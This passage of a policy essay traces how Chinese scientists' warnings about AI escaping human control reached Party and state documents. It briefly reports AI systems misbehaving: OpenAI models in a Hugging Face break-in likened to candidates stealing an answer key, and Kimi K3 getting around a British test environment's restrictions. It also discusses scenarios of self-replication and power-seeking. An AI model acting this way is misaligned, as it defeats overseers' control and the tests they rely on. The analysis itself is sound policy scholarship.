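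The law is less strict than it sounds. Nobody has a common unit for safety and capability, so a laboratory can't tell how far it is from the diagonal. A laboratory that knew its safety work was behind could return to the line by slowing the development of its models or by hiring more safety researchers, and Zhou mostly asks for the second. Logogram calls the ladder confusing in places and says his team trained SafeWork-R1, its flagship "safe by design" model, much like ordinary models. But Zhou can show officials research results as well as a slogan. Logogram also credits his laboratory with one of the largest and best bodies of safety research in China, including much of the country's best testing for dangerous abilities.

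### Xue Lan and rules that can change

Xue's main idea about regulation is "agile governance". Laws take years to write, and the technology changes in the meantime, so he wants regulators to step in early with light rules and revise them often. The governance expert committee he chairs included agile governance among the eight principles it published in 2019. The idea suits a government that wants both growth and control, because officials don't have to choose between them in advance.

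Regulating AI in response to problems works best when mistakes can be corrected. A regulator can tighten a rule on deepfakes after a wave of fraud, but might not get a second chance if a system escapes human control. Zeng made much the same point in January, when he said that AI governance had to stop reacting to problems after they appear.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study they led for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Contributors to the study include Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and staff of Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. They recommend a fast response to common harms that spread quickly. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous abilities and set limits before release, and to keep a way to shut a system down.

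The study is much milder than Zeng's speeches. Its summary ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing problems, describes the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks as "insufficiently understood", and does not call for anyone to slow down. The study states that it represents no individual's position, so it is weak evidence of what Xue or Zhang thinks. It may be milder simply because that was necessary to get so many companies to take part.

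On 29 April 2026 Xue and Zeng also joined a discussion on Capitol Hill by video, at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. The American-based researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger attended in person. They discussed runaway AI and whether China and the United States could cooperate on it. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, found the discussion sound and well informed but quotes none of the speakers. Two weeks later, after a summit in Beijing, Donald Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", though the timing doesn't show that the professors influenced this. But two advisers to the Chinese state were willing to discuss catastrophic AI risk with a foreign senator, so they probably didn't expect serious trouble at home for doing so.

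### How they see an American lead

Only Zhu comes close to describing an American lead in AGI as a decisive threat. If AGI is like an atomic bomb and the first country to build it holds the winning card, an American win would put China in serious trouble. But Zhu spelled out only what China would gain by winning, and left readers to infer what would happen if it lost. He has since spent more effort arguing that America's lead is less solid than it looks.

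Bai worried that developed countries were trying to dominate AI, which is a fear of falling behind in an industry and in national strength. Wang tells people to stop dwelling on the race. In the remarks described here, the others mostly discuss risk as something all countries share, and they don't say what would happen to China if an American company built AGI first. They may well have views on it, but a scientist who believed that the United States was about to win a decisive advantage might reserve that for a private report.

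Zeng wants slightly slower progress towards superintelligence, and Huang once supported a six-month pause. Zhang Bo has said that machines more intelligent than people should be restricted. None of them publicly asks China to slow down while others continue.

### Who speaks in public

These scientists are not a random sample of the people who advise China's leaders. CPPCC members talk to reporters every March because publicity is part of their job, while anyone working on military AI has good reason to say nothing. Logogram chose Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo because they were among the most vocal on safety, so we can't tell from their prominence how common their views are. Foreign readers also depend on translators, who have more reason to translate a warning of extinction or a comparison with the atomic bomb than a mathematician's remarks on economic data.

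According to Logogram, experts generally avoid contradicting Party policy and sometimes repeat a message they have been given, but they have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't made up its mind. The leadership still seems undecided about superintelligence, so scientists' statements about it are better evidence of their real views than their remarks on, say, self-reliance in chips, where the Party's position is clear.

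Chinese scientists may be discussing the risks of AI even when little appears in English. Huang had been writing about them in Chinese for ten years when Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, told Congress in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China.

The table gives each scientist's position in brief. "None known" under academy status means that the person doesn't appear to be an academician.

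| Name | Academy status | Known access to leaders | View of risk | View of competition | Latest dated statement cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun | None known | CPPCC member | Wants safe AGI, through values built into the system | AGI is a strategic prize; China needs its own route | July 2026 |
| Bai Chunli | Sciences | Former president of the Academy of Sciences | Not a theme of his 2023 speech | China must fix weak core technology with a national effort | May 2023 |
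| Pan Yunhe | Engineering | Led the AI 2.0 study; headed the advisory committee for the 2017 plan | Little on loss of control | Better AI for industry and cities | 2019 |
| Wang Jian | Engineering | CPPCC member | Not a theme of his 2026 interview | China should win by contributing most | March 2026 |
| Zhang Bo | Sciences | Past expert role in the 863 programme | Today's AI is already unreliable; superintelligence could be catastrophic | Stresses international cooperation | 2023 |
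| Wu Jiangxing | Engineering | No AI briefing on record | Flaws are unavoidable, so systems must survive them | Safe use of parts China can't trust | 2020 |
| Zeng Yi | None known | Governance expert committee; CnAISDA | Extinction is possible; slow down slightly | Opposes an arms race | November 2026 (joint study); July 2026 (own remarks) |
| Huang Tiejun | None known | Chairs a state-backed laboratory | Serious; build stronger defences | Not prominent in his remarks on risk | Mid-2025 |
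| Zhou Bowen | None known | Directs a state-backed laboratory | Safety must keep pace with capability | Not prominent in his remarks on risk | July 2024 |
| Xue Lan | None known | Chairs the governance expert committee; three Politburo lectures | Serious; rules must adapt quickly | Favours cooperation on safety | April 2026 (no quotations published by Wong) |

A scientist with an old date in the last column may have spoken since. This matters most for Zhang Bo, whose dismissal of AI-made weapons predates ChatGPT, and for Zhou, whose laboratory has published a good deal of safety research since his speech in Shanghai.

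## Which of the scientists' warnings appear in Party and state documents?

The scientists' most general warning, that people must keep control of AI, appeared first in an expert committee's ethical norms and later in Xi's speeches. Guidance from China's internet regulator mentions more specific dangers, such as AI systems that copy themselves or seek power. In November 2026 an article in the Party journal *Qiushi* raised the possibility that AI could threaten human survival. No known Party or state document adopts the scientists' more demanding proposals: a minimum share of AI spending for safety, their red lines, and a slowdown by Chinese developers.

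### How much authority each text has

The table below lists the texts roughly from most to least authoritative. This order is a judgement based on who backs each text, not an official ranking. None of the texts is a law passed by the legislature.

| Text | Issuer | Force | Known scientific authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | The Party's Central Committee | Sets tasks for the whole Party and government | None |
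| Speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Officials must follow it, but it creates no rules for companies | None |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi Jinping | A statement of principles that binds no other country | None |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | The internet regulator, jointly with other bodies | Administrative guidance to developers | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | The internet regulator, or bodies under its guidance | Recommendations | None |
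| Ethical norms, September 2021 | The science ministry's governance expert committee | Soft law | Xue Lan's committee, which includes Zeng Yi |
| *Qiushi* articles, July and November 2026 | The journal's editors | None | None; both bylines appear to be pen names |

Among the Party and state documents, only the ethical norms have known scientific authors, and they rank near the bottom. Outsiders can compare the wording of higher-ranking documents with earlier expert statements, but they can't see who wrote the drafts.

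The *Qiushi* articles are easy to overrate because the journal also prints Xi's speeches, and officials have to act on texts that carry Xi's name. An article under a pen name shows that the editors of a leading Party journal found an opinion acceptable to publish. That matters in China, but the article isn't a Politburo decision and doesn't give any ministry a new task.

### The path of "human control"

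In September 2021 the governance expert committee published its "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence". One of the six norms included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan describes this as the first hint that specific concerns about frontier AI were entering policy. He adds that a single ministry had issued the norms, so they didn't necessarily represent the views of the Party leadership. The 2017 plan to make China the world leader in AI has the same "new generation" label, and the committee was adding limits to that programme of rapid development without questioning it.

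In October 2023, Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short document on how countries should govern AI together. It includes a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Within about two years, a sentence from an advisory committee had become a principle that Xi presented to other countries. The initiative also asks for AI technologies to be available under open-source terms, so Xi was promoting the spread of AI as well as control over it.

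This is the clearest case of expert wording reaching China's top leaders. But the phrase is short and researchers abroad had used similar language for years, so Xi's staff may not have taken it from the committee. It is also vague, because the "human" in control could be the user, the company or the Party, and a company can't tell from the sentence what it has to be able to do.

In May 2026, regulators issued more specific joint guidelines on AI agents. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, summarises them. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by an agent, intervene, block it and recover from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. Gao Wen and his co-authors had made a similar proposal in 2021, for monitoring software and an outside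 mechanism to interrupt a machine.

The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system flaws. Given the other risks on the list, the phrase probably covers mundane failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. But if an agent tried to escape, an operator would first need the same ability to notice the misbehavior and stop it. The guidelines therefore give the scientists who fear such an escape a little of what they wanted, though perhaps for other reasons.

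### One clause in the Third Plenum decision

In July 2024, Party leaders held the Third Plenum, a meeting that takes place about once every five years to set economic and social policy. Its decision includes a single clause on AI safety. In the Party's English version, the leaders call on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan suggests that a more direct translation would be to establish "an AI safety supervision and regulation system". He doesn't think the clause shows which threats the leaders had in mind or what kind of oversight they wanted.

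The clause is in a large section on national security, under the heading of public security governance. The same subsection covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological dangers, and a call to strengthen cybersecurity comes immediately before the clause. A different section deals with the content that generative AI produces. Sheehan is therefore confident that the leaders were thinking of large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, and that *anquan* here doesn't mean censorship.

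This is unusually good evidence about the word, better than the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable". The drafters didn't balance the clause with praise for AI's benefits, as most of the later texts do, though the decision as a whole is largely about the economy.

The commentaries that the Party published in the following weeks emphasized different risks. An official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". The State Council's 2017 plan had listed almost the same concerns, so the explainer may simply have reused old language. An opinion article in *People's Daily* came closer to Yao and Zhang's fears, stressing the potential risks of large models and calling for research into "frontier safety technology". But an opinion article can't settle what a Central Committee decision means, even in the Committee's own newspaper.

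### Self-replication, power and a sudden leap

Two months after the plenum, the first edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework appeared under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to The Straits Times, it was the first such Chinese document to include an explicit scenario of future loss of control. The framework says it can't be ruled out that AI will one day obtain outside resources by itself, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and then compete with humans for control.

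That was a departure for the internet regulator, which had now published a scenario that would have suited an IDAIS statement.

Two of its elements, self-replication and power-seeking, were among the red lines that the IDAIS scientists had drawn in Beijing six months before. The mention of self-awareness is closer to Gao's 2021 paper. All of these ideas were also circulating internationally, so the drafters may not have taken them from Chinese scientists.

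The scientists wanted to forbid self-replication, and a developer who read their Beijing statement would know what to avoid building. The framework's scenario only describes self-replication as possible, so a developer would learn from it only that the regulator had considered the danger.

The regulator released an expanded edition in September 2025, which added that AI could undergo a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquired resources, replicated itself and sought power. If an AI system gained abilities gradually, testers might catch it early, but a leap could leave them with tests designed for a much weaker system. In 2021, Gao and his co-authors had already raised a related doubt about early tests.

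The 2025 edition also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The principle puts application first and gives officials no rule for cases where the two conflict. An expert later interpreted it on the regulator's website as a guard against risks that threaten human survival and development, and mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose". A reference to human survival therefore appeared on a Chinese government website before one appeared in *Qiushi*, but only in an expert's interpretation of a recommendation.

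The third edition came out on 14 September 2026. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), an agency report, says the new edition updates the classification of risks and makes recommendations on technical safeguards and governance. It doesn't say whether the edition still includes the scenarios of self-replication and a sudden leap.

A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, promoted the new edition the next day when reporters asked him about warnings from American AI researchers. He said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". He also said that China puts equal emphasis on AI development and security, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. Guo was speaking for the government, so his words carry more political weight than the framework's, but he was answering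 foreign journalists shortly before Xi was due to meet Donald Trump.

The London signatories' warnings about hacking concerned frontier models in general. On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in a government outlet about two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to The Straits Times, he said they could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure and called for stronger AI *anquan* across the board. Chen may never have read the London statement, but his article shows how easily a scientific warning about dangerous models can become a warning about foreign ones.

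### What Xi said in July 2026

Xi spoke about AI risk twice in nine days. On 8 July he told the assembled academicians that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly evident. He asked for close tracking of new technologies and for "safe and controllable" science, and told them to coordinate development with *anquan* (safety or security). Zheng Nanning had used the same metaphor, but it is far too common to show that Xi took it from him.

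On 17 July Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there since it began in 2018. The Straits Times reports that he wanted the authorities to pay close attention to both intrinsic and derivative risks, and said AI should "always remain under human control". The committee had used nearly the same phrase in 2021.

The word "intrinsic" may also have an academic history. It probably translates *neisheng*, sometimes rendered as "endogenous", a term Wu Jiangxing made central to his work on network security. Chinese security specialists now use the term widely, so its use in the speech doesn't show that Wu had any part in it.

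A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), lists the questions and proposals in Xi's speech. Xi asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up, and how everyone can benefit as the gap between countries grows. He then made four proposals:

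- openness and innovation-driven development;
- greater awareness of risk, to keep AI safe and controllable;
- respect for different civilisations;
- better global governance.

The programme lists development first and risk second. The risk proposal still makes up a quarter of it, a larger share than AI risk had in the April 2025 readout.

Xi used *anquan* against Washington in the same speech. Ma (2026) reports in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* that Xi called on countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He also objected to putting one country's security above that of others, and asked for more support for AI in poorer countries. Readers in Beijing would recognise that he was criticising American export controls. So Xi wanted governments to take the dangers of AI more seriously, and also to stop citing them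 as a reason to withhold the technology.

Xi does not mention extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion in either news report. He could have said "always" and "under human control" because he feared all three, or because he was worried only about careless companies and faulty software.

The speech may lead to rules. In August, according to The Straits Times, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Research comes well before a draft, and he apparently did not indicate whether such a law would cover loss of control.

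### Keeping technology a tool

Two days before the Shanghai speech, *Qiushi* published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans") by Wen Ping (2026). Sinocism, which translated it, says Wen Ping is a pen name used for commentaries. Wen Ping is mostly worried about people handing their judgement over to algorithms, rather than the loss of control that the title suggests. Wen Ping writes that these people come to see themselves in terms of "parameters" and "user profiles", and that those who can't question the systems that distribute jobs and information become "data nodes". Wen Ping blames this on a Western habit of measuring everything by efficiency, and draws on Marx, Confucius and a story about a skilled butcher for a solution.

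The recommendations are conventional and include clearer laws, ethics reviews from research to deployment, accountability for companies and better public understanding of AI. Wen Ping also calls AI a powerful engine that deserves to be met "with open arms", and denies wanting to oppose technology. The article isn't about AI systems that resist being switched off, though its title would cover them.

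One sentence in the article does suggest that an expert's words reached a more senior publication. Yang Jianlei (2026) was one of three experts invited to comment on AI by another Party theory periodical, *Hongqi Wengao*. In June, Yang wrote in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* that however exquisite the algorithms and however vast the computing clusters, AI is in essence still materialised labour and an extension of human intellect. Five weeks later the same sentence appeared in *Qiushi* with an added clause about complex model architectures. Wen Ping could have copied it from Yang, or both could have used the same earlier text.

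Either way, the sentence is reassuring. Yang uses it to argue that AI is a tool of production without consciousness or values of its own. He thinks panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement, and he spends much of the article on China's dependence on foreign chips and the case for self-reliance. The closest match in wording between an expert and *Qiushi* in 2026 therefore reflects a view of AI quite unlike the one in Gao's 2021 paper.

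Zhong Yan's commentary of 24 July, about the break-in at Hugging Face earlier that month, is much closer to the scientists' fears. Zhong Yan compares OpenAI's models to exam candidates who break out of the exam hall and ransack the teachers' office for the answer key. The commentary then retells Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and turns the Earth's resources into them. Such a machine removes obstacles because they are in the way of its task, not out of malice.

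Gao and his co-authors left out this part of Bostrom's case. All the experts quoted on whether AI might escape control are foreign. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of complete loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent, while Yann LeCun thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan concludes that more and more people regard the risk as real.

In the commentary, Zhong Yan also argues that the American approach is to blame because it leaves too much to the market, and cites the incident as proof. This argument became harder to defend in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

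### The November article

The strongest warning is in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; Qing Yuan, 2026), published in *Qiushi*'s issue 22 of 2026, dated 16 November. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. He or she adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*), AI might develop goals that don't match human expectations, and that there might even be major *anquan* risks "that threaten human survival".

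The byline, Qing Yuan, is probably a pen name, like Wen Ping. Nobody seems to have publicly identified who is behind it. When Yu Xiaohui wrote about AI in *Qiushi* in May, the journal gave his post as president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, but Qing Yuan's byline has no job title or institution. Readers therefore can't tell whether Qing Yuan is an editor, a ministry's writing team or someone who had consulted scientists.

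*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan called the article the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It also reports that some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, which could mean little more than the rapid progress of recent years. The context favours the stronger meaning, since Qing Yuan connects the term with machines that acquire goals of their own. Under either reading, the article still warns of a threat to human survival.

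Other parts of the article suggest that the phrase was not incidental. Qing Yuan says that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, and that traditional assessments can't easily predict the limits of their abilities. The article also describes automated attacks that used AI against water and electricity systems in several cities during 2026. If that account is right, some of what the London signatories had predicted for the year to April 2027 was already happening. However, Qing Yuan doesn't name the cities or say how skilled the attackers were.

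Qing Yuan uses the warning as one of several arguments for global cooperation. The paragraph lists forged recordings of politicians, attacks on infrastructure, autonomous weapons and threats to human survival, and concludes that no country can manage such risks alone. Qing Yuan then complains of inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of venture capital in the industry. Later, Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of repeatedly imposing export controls and forming small clubs outside the United Nations.

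Qing Yuan calls AI a strategic technology that creates new productive forces and strongly drives sustainable growth. The article's first recommendation is to use AI to speed up governance, with more work on trustworthy systems and risk detection. According to jacquesthibs, the article doesn't call for slowing down.

Quoting one sentence of this article, even accurately, could misleadingly suggest that China's leaders are worried about extinction. Quoting only Yu Xiaohui's (2026) article from six months earlier in the same journal could also mislead. That article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, covers the frontier of AI and the "competitive landscape", and begins with Xi's view of AI as a major driver of industrial transformation. *Qiushi* published both articles, and neither was a decision. The change in November was that a writer in a leading Party journal could treat human extinction as a serious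 possibility without attributing the idea to foreigners.

### Proposals that officials haven't adopted

The table shows what the public record contains about the progress of seven of the scientists' requests. A ministry may be working on some of them in private.

| Proposal | Who backed it | Furthest known point in the official system |
|---|---|---|
| A third of AI research and development budgets for safety | Yao, Xue and others in October 2023; the Oxford and Beijing IDAIS signatories | None |
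| Red lines that no AI system may cross | The Beijing signatories, including Yao, Zhang and Xue | A risk framework from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Registration of the largest training runs | The Beijing signatories | None |
| Independent approval before further training or release | The Venice signatories | Standards that allow developers to commission outside assessments |
| Delayed release of models with dangerous abilities | The London signatories, including Yao and Zhang | None |
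| A way to stop a dangerous system | Gao and his co-authors; the Oxford signatories | The 2026 guidelines on agents, in part |
| Slightly slower progress towards superintelligence | Zeng Yi | An interview in *People's Daily* |

Officials have taken up the proposals that leave developers free to keep building. For example, they ask companies to monitor AI agents, and they allow outside assessments but apparently don't require them before release. The Straits Times notes that China hasn't proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has advocated, but that under its standards, outside bodies would test and audit open models.

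Lack of access can't explain why the spending share is missing from the Party and state documents. Xue Lan co-authored the 2023 paper that proposed it, and he chairs the committee that wrote the 2021 norms. Few people in China were in a better position to propose the figure to a ministry. He may have tried and failed, or never tried. Its absence is only weak evidence that leaders rejected the idea, since a speech or a technical framework wouldn't normally contain a budget rule.

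Red lines need agreement between governments, and Qing Yuan mentions them mainly to explain why governments haven't agreed. The article says that countries with different values draw their ethical red lines in different places on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data. None of these is among the five lines the scientists agreed on in Beijing. A ban on AI systems that copy themselves doesn't obviously depend on whether a country cares more about individual rights or the right to development, so it might be easier to negotiate than the subjects Qing Yuan chose.

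The closest thing to progress came three days after the article, when Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed "to do some joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary added that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's own short record of the meeting adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. Until the two governments publish a text, Trump's remark is evidence that they are willing to talk, but not that they have agreed on a red line.

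The request to slow down has met open opposition. In July Zhong Yan wrote that the answer to risk was never to refuse to develop and use AI, and recommended faster governance alongside development. Zhong Yan didn't address Zeng's actual request, which was only for a slightly slower pace. The state press has, however, told readers about a far stricter idea than Zeng's. When China Daily ran his interview in English, the editors introduced it with an open letter calling for a temporary "prohibition" on developing superintelligence.

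State media were ruder about the idea in late November, after a *New York Times* opinion article predicted that China would come to fear AI and clamp down on its own companies. The *Global Times* column "The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI" compared the prediction to fiction. It contrasted China's steady progress with an American debate over whether to "arbitrarily slow AI development". *Global Times* is known for combative commentary, and an unsigned column there, like a *Qiushi* article, is not an official decision. Still, it is hard to imagine the column appearing if the leadership had been preparing the public for a slowdown.

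Gao Wen has also rejected a slowdown. At an AI forum in Hong Kong, he said that development was the main thing and that fear alone was no reason for restrictions that hold AI back. He said regulators should focus on making systems reliable and trustworthy. The Russian news site SIA reported his remarks in *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, taking them from the Russian agency TASS, which took them from the *South China Morning Post*. The exact words have therefore been translated at least twice, but the position fits his record.

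Gao's one exception was that he would restrict systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. These are close to the systems in his 2021 paper. The exception could turn out to be large. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A regulator who applied the exception literally might have to begin by restricting work at these two companies.

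## Did scientists cause the change, or did something else?

In 2018 Xi asked officials to prevent AI's "potential risks". By July 2026 he was asking for measures against loss of control. Scientists and policy scholars are the most likely source of the idea that an AI system could escape human control. They are a weaker explanation for the rest of the change, including the attention to hacking and the greater alarm in autumn 2026.

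### Asking what would be surprising

Political scientists often study the causes of a single event by process tracing. They list the possible causes, then ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given cause had been at work, and how likely if it hadn't. Evidence that would probably exist either way is almost useless, however striking it looks. Teachers use the same reasoning when they conclude that two pupils who made the same odd mistake probably copied, since pupils working separately would be much less likely to share an odd mistake than a right answer.

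Three tests can help identify what caused a change. The first is whether the supposed cause came before the change. If it came later, it can be ruled out, but coming earlier proves little, because many things come before any speech. The second is whether the text contains a phrase or idea that the drafters would probably not have produced on their own. The third is whether someone who held the view helped write the text. Knowing this would settle most of the argument, but the drafts are secret.

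### How much is one phrase worth?

In 2021, the science ministry's expert committee called for AI to be "always under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in 2023, and Sheehan says it echoed the committee's document. How strong is this as evidence that Xi's drafters borrowed from the committee?

The numbers below are invented to show the reasoning. Suppose that before reading the initiative, you thought there was a 30% chance that its drafters would borrow from the committee on this point. If they did, the phrase would have an 80% chance of appearing. If they didn't, it would still have a 40% chance, because the Party had wanted "controllable" AI since 2017 and researchers abroad used similar language.

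In 100 such cases, the drafters would borrow in 30, and the phrase would appear in 24 of those. It would also appear in 28 of the 70 cases where they didn't borrow. The drafters would therefore have borrowed in 24 of the 52 cases where the phrase appears, or 46%. Seeing the phrase should raise the estimated probability of borrowing from 30% to 46%, which is still slightly less likely than not.

Nearly everything depends on how common the phrase would have been without the committee:

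| Illustrative chance that the phrase appears without borrowing | Belief in borrowing after seeing it (from 30%) |
|---|---|
| 10% (a rare phrase) | 77% |
| 40% (fairly common) | 46% |
| 60% (very common) | 36% |

Leaders can also borrow a phrase without being persuaded. If they had come to share the scientists' fear in only one in three cases of borrowing, the 46% would fall to about 15%. Later repetitions add very little evidence, since Chinese officials repeat a phrase once Xi has used it.

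Xi's speech of July 2026 contains a better match. According to Xinhua's commentary on it, he wanted AI to be a "trusted tool" for people and said that measures to prevent loss of control must improve in good time. Ten months earlier, the internet regulator's safety framework had set out the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". "Trusted" is common in Chinese AI policy, but "loss of control" is more distinctive, and Xi's older slogans didn't include it.

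Whoever wrote the speech therefore seems to have known the framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a standards roadmap that shows growing concern over loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. But the framework's public record names no scientific author, so Xi's words can be traced only as far as the regulator, not to any particular scientist.

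### The Party already wanted control

The Communist Party has long wanted to control any important technology, whether or not scientists warn about it. In June 2026 an essay in *People's Daily* quoted Xi on preventing AI's potential risks and protecting national security. The quotation matches what he told the Politburo in 2018 almost word for word, so it didn't require new scientific advice.

The revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, follows the same pattern. In an article on Huanqiu, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan points out that Article 3 now puts cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership and Xi's broad doctrine of national security.

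This explanation fits the timing well and accounts for words like "controllable" and "reliable", but it explains the details much less well. The Party usually worries about who controls a technology, such as foreign suppliers, hostile governments or private companies. That worry wouldn't lead an official to write about software that copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for power, as the regulator's 2024 framework did. Whoever drafted that passage knew the AI safety literature or had talked to someone who did.

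That person needn't have been a famous scientist. The ChinAI newsletter issue *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* says that Chinese scholars and policymakers follow foreign debates on AI governance closely. A well-read official could have taken the scenario directly from a British or American report.

### A seat where the rules are made

A diplomatic explanation fits the timing of the 2023 initiative well. Xi introduced it in October, a few weeks before China attended Britain's AI Safety Summit. If China's government expected others to write the rules without it, it had good reason to show that it could discuss human control too. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister it sent to the summit, was a former AI researcher, according to Sheehan.

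The ambition has grown since 2023, when the concern was to avoid exclusion. In August 2026 the theory page of *People's Daily* carried an article by a vice-president of Fudan University, which the university titles in English *China's Threefold Path in Leading Global AI Governance* (Chen, 2026). Xi also gave his July speech to an international conference, which issued action plans on AI cooperation and ethics.

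But diplomacy can't explain texts that Beijing wrote mainly for its own officials. The committee's norms came out two years before the British summit. The Party's 2024 plenum put its clause on AI safety among domestic dangers such as contaminated food and epidemics, where it would have won over few foreign governments.

A diplomatic motive does not rule out scientific influence. A government that wants to be heard on frontier risk needs people who can discuss it competently, such as Yao and Xue. Diplomats may have brought the scientists' language into official documents for their own reasons.

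### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026 a magazine run by the internet regulator posted his article on building a strong AI security barrier. The financial news site JRJ reproduced his list of six risks:

- **Political security.** Hostile forces use forged video, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and threaten the political system.
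- **Cyberattacks.** American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber speed up the search for software flaws and endanger critical infrastructure.
- **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign spies use AI to gather data, while careless Chinese users feed sensitive information to foreign AI products.
- **Technological monopoly.** "Relevant countries" restrict exports and set closed standards in the name of national security.
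- **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms can amplify bias, and it is unclear who is responsible for automated decisions.
- **War.** AI has moved from a supporting part to a key one, as in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

Chen attributes nearly all the danger to people, most of them foreign, and loss of control isn't on the list. Even when he discusses a popular open-source agent tool nicknamed "Lobster", he worries that outsiders could take remote control of a user's device. Mint also noticed that he put political security at the centre, ahead of whether advanced AI might escape human control.

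The security minister's first remedy is therefore the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and of data, according to United Daily News. He also wants a supervision platform for AI *anquan*, better monitoring and early warning, and regular guidance on preventing risks. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao adds that he called for more research on chips, development frameworks and basic theory, so he evidently wants China to build more AI despite his worries about it.

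The article came too late to have caused anything Xi said in July. In it, Chen also reviewed Xi's statements on AI, so on this occasion he was following the leader. It wasn't a sudden reaction to events either. The Hong Kong news service etnet places it in the magazine's eighth issue of the year, so he may have written it during the summer. China Daily's *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) covered an article he wrote for a magazine managed by the regulator the previous September. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) describes another in *Qiushi* in April, which listed technological competition between great powers among six threats to China.

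His ministry, however, had been warning about AI for years. In an older article, reported by Liu in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure*, Chen warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare". According to Cai in the South China Morning Post, the ministry once warned that technology like ChatGPT might "fundamentally change the existing national security landscape". The security services could therefore have influenced Xi's calls for monitoring and emergency response well before September 2026. But they are an unlikely source of the idea that a machine might escape, because their published lists emphasise other things.

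Their strongest evidence is about who wrote the documents. In January 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee circulated a draft guide to the safe application of AI that names 51 drafters and 22 organisations. One of the organisations is the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign researchers have linked to Chen's ministry. Others include the regulator's technical centre, two state banks, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. None of the prominent scientists discussed here is on the list. ChinAI likewise found that a state institute's report on AI *anquan* had four authors, one of whom was affiliated with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

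That doesn't rule out the scientists as a cause, since famous professors rarely draft technical guides and both documents have far less authority than a speech by Xi. But in the few cases where outsiders can see who wrote a document, it was security officials and engineers.

Scientists were also writing about hacking. At least two months before Chen's article, the Academy of Sciences' journal published a paper by Chen Kai, Feng Dengguo and colleagues on increasingly hidden and fast-changing attacks that use AI. It appeared in a section for the academy's think-tank work. The paper came early enough to have influenced Chen's article, but the ministry has its own specialists and hardly needed a journal to learn about hacking.

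### The break-ins of 2026

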